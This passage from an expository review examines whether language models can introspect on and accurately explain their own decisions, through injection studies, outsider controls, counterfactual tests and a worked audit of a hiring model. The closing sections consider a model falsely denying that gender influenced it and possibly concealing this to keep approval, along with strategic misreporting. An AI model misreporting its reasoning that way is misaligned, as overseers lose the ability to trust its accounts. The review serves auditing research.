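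The wrong guesses were often the same word. Of the 4,733 times that Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 3,542 times, or 75%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, as when someone who half remembers "violin" says "cello". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They attribute correct guesses to the insertion making the model more likely to produce that word.

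Two further experiments suggest that detection and identification are at least partly separate. In one, the researchers made the model say the concept word early in the conversation, where it would normally say "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6% to 24%. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was smaller, from 23% to 34%. In the other experiment, they stopped the insertion before the model began its answer, and correct identification fell sharply.

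The uniform mistakes show only that the models had no useful information about the concept on the trials where they guessed wrong. They may have recognised the concept outright on some of the other trials, since a mechanism that either succeeds or fails completely would also produce mistakes unrelated to the concept. Lindsey also found that his models did not react equally to every disturbance. Opus 4.1 was best at noticing and identifying abstract nouns such as "justice". It noticed random patterns only when they were about four times as strong as his usual insertions, and even then in only nine of 100 trials. Detection may therefore depend partly on what is inserted, even if the model cannot identify it.

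Lederman and Mahowald's account combines a real signal with an explanation made up afterwards, so they compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's. The comparison is loose, because Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know very well what they are thinking about but are wrong about its causes, while these models were wrong about the content of the thought.

A more basic doubt is whether the model detects inserted thoughts at all. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions that were closer to the original than Lindsey's unrelated ones. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an inserted thought as to say that it had received one itself. At those layers, the insertion seems to have made Qwen more likely to say "yes" to questions of this kind. They therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one such setting, Qwen still said 29% of the time that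 it could feel hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an inserted thought more often than it made either of these claims, so they believe that some real detection remains. But they have already revised their interpretation of the question about another model once, after deciding that their earlier analysis was incomplete.

If that interpretation is right, only the difference between the rates is evidence of introspection, and Qwen's detection rate of up to 54% for insertions greatly overstates its ability to introspect.

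Models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which a model denied detecting an inserted concept, and read its middle layers as if they produced the answer directly. In these layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as when nothing had been inserted. Later layers suppressed this difference before the model answered. A general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result, because inserting a concept made "yes" less likely on unrelated questions. These denials resemble the dissociations that psychologists look for in people, except that the hidden signal appears in the model's activations rather than its behavior.

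### Whether a choice and its explanation share a cause

If introspection means examining one's own state, a model's report may not count as introspection, because the choice and the report could have a common cause. Atkinson and colleagues look for just such a common cause. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and argue that a report is grounded if the same parts of the model produce both the choice and the report. Someone who wants to know why a model chose a condo may not care whether the model examined its own state, as long as the explanation comes from whatever made it choose.

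Atkinson and colleagues propose a test for this that does not require reading the report. They reused two versions of their Qwen3-32B model, the earlier one that described its preferences badly and the later one that described them accurately. They gave each version an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and trained the adapter to choose for one new character. They made many pairs of adapters this way, using the same character and training examples for both adapters in a pair. They kept the 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one built on the later version gave accurate reports.

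For every part of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. This gave two lists of numbers, *d* for deciding and *r* for reporting, which they compared using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*d*₁*r*₁ + *d*₂*r*₂ + …) ÷ (√(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …) × √(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + …))

Suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute 3, 1 and 0 to its choices. If they contribute 2, 1 and 0 to its reports, the similarity is 0.99, because the same parts contribute most to both. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3 to its reports, the similarity is only 0.10.

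The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The parts that mattered most for reporting were at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Those that mattered most for choosing were also at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. This agrees with the researchers' earlier evidence that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough.

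These contributions were estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's parts by how much they mattered for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is better evidence for a shared cause than the estimates are, because it shows that parts chosen for their role in one task also influence the other.

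In this comparison, every accurate reporter was built on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version. The two versions had trained for different lengths of time, which could have changed the similarity regardless of how accurate the reports were. Using 32 pairs does not fix this weakness in the design, because they were all built on the same two versions.

Atkinson and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. It used only the earlier version, in which reports were more accurate for some of the 100 original characters than for others. If shared structure makes reports accurate, similarity should have been higher for the characters with more accurate reports. It was only slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38), so similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers describe this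 as preliminary evidence that can't stand on its own.

Researchers cannot yet use the method to decide whether to believe a particular model. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, and the average score of the inaccurate reporters was only one standard deviation below the accurate reporters' average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one accurate reporter in six would score lower than the average inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues consider a high score good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score only weak evidence that it is inaccurate.

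The researchers suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right weights through a mechanism unconnected with its choices. Such a model would resemble the women who correctly said that good grades had raised their opinion of a job applicant, when outsiders who had never seen the application said the same. The researchers could check the model's report because they had chosen its preferences themselves, as five weights in a simple sum. They do not know whether the method would work for the more complicated reasons behind a model's ordinary answers, where nobody has the correct weights to compare with the report.

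## How to test an AI system's explanation of its own decision

Nobody knows in advance what drives a model's ordinary answers, but anyone who can rerun the model can test its explanations of them. If the explanation is that a detail did not matter, the tester can change that detail and see whether the answer changes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short computer program containing a function that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

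### What carries over from research on people

An awareness test has to cover the information a person actually used, and the same is true for a model. A model that screens job applicants might not use the "gender" box but still be influenced by first names. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care, deals with this by changing a patient's gender and first name together, then each one alone.

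The test also has to be sensitive. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved in many situations, for example how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the models to predict this behaviour. When a model estimated its own rates from a description of each situation, its estimates barely correlated with its behaviour (0.04), but the correlation was 0.22 when it only had to choose which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour.

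Asking people promptly matters because they forget. It matters for a different reason with a model, which can still process the whole conversation when the question comes. If the auditor asks in a new conversation, or after the developer has updated the model, the explanation may come from a system that lacks the relevant information. The auditor should therefore ask in the original conversation and check the explanation in a new one, where the model cannot simply repeat its earlier answer.

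Comparing self-reports with an outsider's guesses is at least as important for models as for people, because models learned how to explain decisions from text that people wrote. A model can give the usual reasons for rejecting a job applicant even if it has no information about why it rejected a particular applicant.

### What does not carry over

Developers can train a model to give explanations that users like, accurate or not, without changing how it makes decisions. A reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model decides. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, by an average of 15 percentage points. People also judge themselves favourably, so this result does not show that training caused the bias.

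A model's written reasoning can also influence the decision it describes. If a screening model writes "I will ignore gender" before deciding, writing that may make it more likely to ignore gender. An auditor should therefore record whether the reasoning came before or after the decision, and let the model write the same kind of reasoning during the test as it does in normal use.

Unlike a psychologist studying people, the auditor can also have a model make the same decision hundreds of times in separate conversations, changing one detail in half of them.

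### Whether studies of models lack an outsider

A 2026 post on an online forum argues that research on AI introspection has left out Nisbett and Wilson's most important control, which is to test how well an outsider would do. The post surveys the forum's posts on introspection and reports that none of the experiments on models included this test. It points out that a model's 70% accuracy at predicting itself is less impressive if an outsider who has read its past conversations also scores 70%.

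They are right about why the control matters, but the criticism does not apply to the whole field. Binder and colleagues had compared self-prediction with prediction by a second model in 2024, and Plunkett and colleagues had used the original models, before fine-tuning, as a kind of outsider. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain those same computations, even when the other models were more capable.

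Other comparisons found that the model had no advantage over an outside predictor. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which a model was given a false statement, such as "Rome is the capital of France". The model had to predict two measurements of its own activations, which showed how strongly it favoured the true answer and the false one. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%, so the model's level of accuracy did not require access to its own activations.

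Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each learned from about 24,000 examples of either its own behaviour or the other's. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation but had no such training, did about as well or slightly better. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

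Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations written in ordinary language. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted what each would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

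gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

For the outsider comparison, the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Among the leading models in five families, such as Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, average gains were 30% to 36% with a model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with the substitute. The model's own explanation was better in every case, but the substitute provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The substitute might have provided more if the model that wrote it had been told whose decision it was explaining. The substitute models had explained only their own answers, and had no record of how the other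 model usually decided.

Blandfort and Pawar's study, which appeared shortly after the forum post, used a wider range of outsiders. The correlations below show how well each prediction matched a model's measured behaviour.

| Information available | Who or what the prediction came from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
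| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| The model's past behaviour | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's past behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but answering about themselves clearly gave the models no advantage. The largest and newest models did not do significantly better than the small ones. However, all the correlations are low, and they concern general tendencies. A model might be poor at estimating how often it gives in to users and still be able to explain accurately why it gave in on one occasion.

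Together, these studies support the view in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack, but only on some tasks and not reliably.

A full control would ask both the model and outsiders what caused a particular decision, then check their answers by changing the supposed cause. The outsiders should include both people and capable models, and they should see everything the model can see and a record of its earlier decisions, as the paid observers did in Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes. If the model's advantage disappears when outsiders get the record, the record was enough to explain that advantage. The test must also use decisions whose causes common sense can get wrong, because otherwise outsiders may score so well that the model has no room to do better.

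Singh and colleagues argue that even if a model outperformed an outsider, this would not prove introspection in the strongest sense, because a model uses internal states in everything it does without necessarily representing them as its own. Someone who only wants an accurate explanation does not have to settle whether the model introspects in that sense.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

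A model can also explain a decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have made the risk low. If the model would have changed its rating only at 110 or below, an answer of "120" is false, while "80" is true but gives the doctor a poor idea of the model's threshold.

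To measure both kinds of failure, the researchers used simple problems in which they could test every possible input. In one, a model estimated from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people, and the researchers recorded the model's answer for every one. The other problems concerned house prices and heart disease. They then asked the model to change each case just enough to reverse its answer, or simply to reverse it, and tried the changed case in a new conversation. They measured how far a successful change overshot:

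excess distance = distance to the model's proposed case − distance to the nearest case that reverses the answer

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

When the seven models were free to make any change, they nearly always reversed the answer, including 97% of the time on the income problem. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. Across all models and problems, only 3% of the proposals were the smallest change that would work. OpenAI's o3 reversed the answer every time, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time.

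When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Success on the income problem fell to 36%. The changes that worked were close to the smallest possible, but the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time. No model did so more than 32% of the time on any problem.

Mayne and colleagues checked some simpler explanations for the failures. They tried 50 wordings of the question to see whether Llama 3.3 70B's answers shifted with the wording, and 91% of its failed changes still failed with all of them. In a separate test, o3 measured distance perfectly, though difficulty measuring it may have held back some models. DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning showed no attempt to predict the model's own answers, and telling the model to predict them raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

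The researchers suggest that training gives models little reason to learn how they decide. In a blog post about the paper, Mayne (2025) concedes that training on long tasks might give them more reason to, since a model plans better if it knows its own abilities. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The experiment also didn't have a different model try to find the line, and that model might have done just as badly.

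These failures are compatible with the later finding that explanations help people or programs predict a model's answers. A doctor who reads "His blood pressure was high" can tell which way the model's answer is likely to move if the pressure were different, even if the model is wrong about the level at which its answer would change.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company uses a model to decide which job applicants to interview. Immediately after a decision, an auditor asks the model whether the applicant's gender played any part, and it answers no.

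1. The auditor takes 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and records the model's decision on each in a separate conversation.
2. She runs the same applications again without changing anything. The model reverses 60 of its decisions, or 6%.
3. She runs them once more with the gender swapped, changing first names, pronouns and anything else that reveals it, but not the qualifications. This time 140 decisions differ from the original ones, or 14%.

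The second step is essential because language models often give different answers to the same question. *EQUITRIAGE* ran 500 identical cases twice for this reason, even though it used the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which swaps names and credentials in 3,000 decisions, reports that GLM-5 changed its decision 1.1% of the time. An auditor cannot interpret a rate that low without knowing how often the model's decision changes when the input stays the same.

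In the example, the swap reversed 8 percentage points more decisions than the rerun did. Suppose that 120 decisions changed only with the swap, 40 only in the rerun, and 20 in both. The standard error of the difference is then

√(120 + 40 − 80² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0124,

or 1.24 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.6 to 10.4 points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

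Counting reversals can miss an effect on borderline applicants. Suppose the model accepts the same application in 50% of runs when it comes from a woman and 90% when it comes from a man. Rerunning the woman's application unchanged will reverse the original decision half the time, and so will swapping her gender. The reversal rates would be the same, even though gender changes the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points.

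The auditor should therefore also check which way the decisions changed. Suppose the model accepted the male version and rejected the female one in 115 of the 140 reversals, and did the opposite in the other 25. Men then have an advantage of 90 acceptances per 1,000 applications, or 9 percentage points. This measure would miss a model that favours men for some jobs and women for others to the same extent, but a count of reversals could reveal the bias. Running each version many times would avoid both problems, but would cost more.

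The model denied that gender affected its decisions, and the audit tests that denial. None of these figures shows which decisions were right. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out that a reversal may correct a mistake or introduce one.

The auditor then tests the rest of the model's explanation. She asks the model how much weight it gave each of five attributes, and asks an outsider who has seen the same job advertisement and applications to guess the weights. To measure the real weights, she gives the model many more applications in which the five attributes vary independently. Each set of weights adds up to 100.

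| Attribute | Measured weight | Model's stated weight | Outsider's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Test score | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| No gap in employment | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Degree | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Being a man | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The outsider's guesses were closer to the measured weights than the model's stated weights were. The guesses have a correlation of 0.90 with the measured weights and were wrong by an average of 4 points per attribute, compared with 0.74 and 8 points for the model. The model's correlation therefore does not by itself show self-knowledge. Five attributes are too few to support a firm conclusion, so the auditor should repeat the comparison for many kinds of job, with several outsiders.

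### When to believe the explanation

In this example, the auditor should reject the model's denial as a description of how it screens applicants. The model's other stated weights are no reason to trust it either, because the outsider did better without access to the model.

The denial could still be true of a particular applicant, because most decisions did not change with the swap. To find out, the auditor can run each version of that person's application 20 times. If the model accepts the male version 18 times and the female version four times, gender almost certainly affects how it treats this application. If it accepts both about equally often, the test provides no evidence that gender mattered in this case.

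Now suppose that the swap had reversed 65 decisions and the rerun 60, with no advantage for either gender. The denial would have passed the test. But if 45 decisions had changed only with the swap and 40 only in the rerun, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The auditor could rule out a large effect on the number of reversals, but not an effect as small as two decisions in 100.

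Passing this test justifies believing the model's denial, because the auditor has checked it. To justify trusting the model's explanations of similar decisions that nobody has checked, its stated weights should also match the measured ones closely across many kinds of job, and do so better than a well-informed outsider's guesses. Even then, the trust should extend only to the kind of decision and the kinds of attribute the auditor tested, and a new version of the model or a different prompt calls for a new audit.

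If the model's explanation is fairly accurate but no better than the outsider's, or if nobody has tested it, it is a hypothesis. It can still be useful, because it suggests which details to change first. Sarkar (2024) takes a stricter view in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that a model's "explanations" do not reflect the process behind its output and are valuable only for encouraging users to think critically. Later evidence suggests that this goes a little too far, because a model's own explanation helps others predict its behavior slightly better than a substitute does.

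An AI system's explanation can also mislead those who use it to predict the system's other decisions. In Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five models making the predictions to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Karvonen and colleagues found that training models to explain their behaviour made their explanations more useful to weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

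### Error, confabulation and concealment

The screening model's false denial could be an error, a confabulation or deliberate concealment. It would be an error if the model drew on information about its own decision but misreported it, for instance by treating a small influence as none. It would be confabulation if the model produced the denial because fair employers normally say such things, without drawing on any information about this decision. It would be deliberate concealment if the model had access to the information that gender mattered when it answered, and withheld it to achieve some goal, such as keeping the company's approval.

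The audit cannot distinguish between these cases because it records only decisions and statements, and the 140 reversals and the "no" would be the same in each. Developers may also have trained the model to answer that it ignores gender, in which case it might give that answer whether or not gender affected its decisions.

Patterns across many explanations provide some evidence. If models were hiding social bias, their explanations should be especially misleading about attributes such as race and sex. In Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study, when models judged whether people had high incomes, explanations were more often misleading about the effects of education and occupation, while race and sex made little difference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding attributes that affect hiring, loan and admission decisions without appearing in the model's reasoning. Such an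 omission fits all three explanations.

An auditor could also change the model's incentives, for example by telling it that an admission will have no consequences. But a model that then admits using gender may only be agreeing with what the question seems to suggest. Blandfort and Pawar tried changing incentives in their experiments and could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

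Evidence from inside the model could help more. A researcher could look for a representation that gender had influenced the decision, remove it, and see whether the model still denied the influence. If the denial depended on that representation, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation. Showing that the model withheld the information for a purpose would take further evidence, such as denials that appear only when an admission would put the model at a disadvantage.
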